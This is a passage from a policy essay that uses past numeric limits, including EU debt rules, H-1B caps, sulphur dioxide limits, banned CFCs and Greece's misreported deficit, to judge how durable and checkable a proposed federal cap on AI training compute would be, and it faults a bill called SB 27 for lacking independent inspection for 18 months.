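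A demanding amendment procedure seems to protect the number in a limit better than it restrains the behaviour. The German and EU numbers are the hardest to change and have not changed, but governments have got around them through exemptions, emergency clauses and weak enforcement. The limits on H-1B visas and sulphur dioxide lasted even though they were set by ordinary law. A federal compute cap would have no more formal protection than those two limits, because Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing a law. A treaty could be harder to amend, but the United States could leave it.

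**Independent checks.** Officials could measure sulphur dioxide at the chimney, and scientists detected the illegal CFCs in the air. Deficits are easier to disguise. In 2009, eight years after joining the euro, Greece admitted that its deficit was several times what it had previously reported. Training compute falls between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide, but only their operators know what the chips inside are doing unless the law gives inspectors access. SB 27 would leave the cap without independent checks for 18 months, just when companies were learning how seriously to take it.
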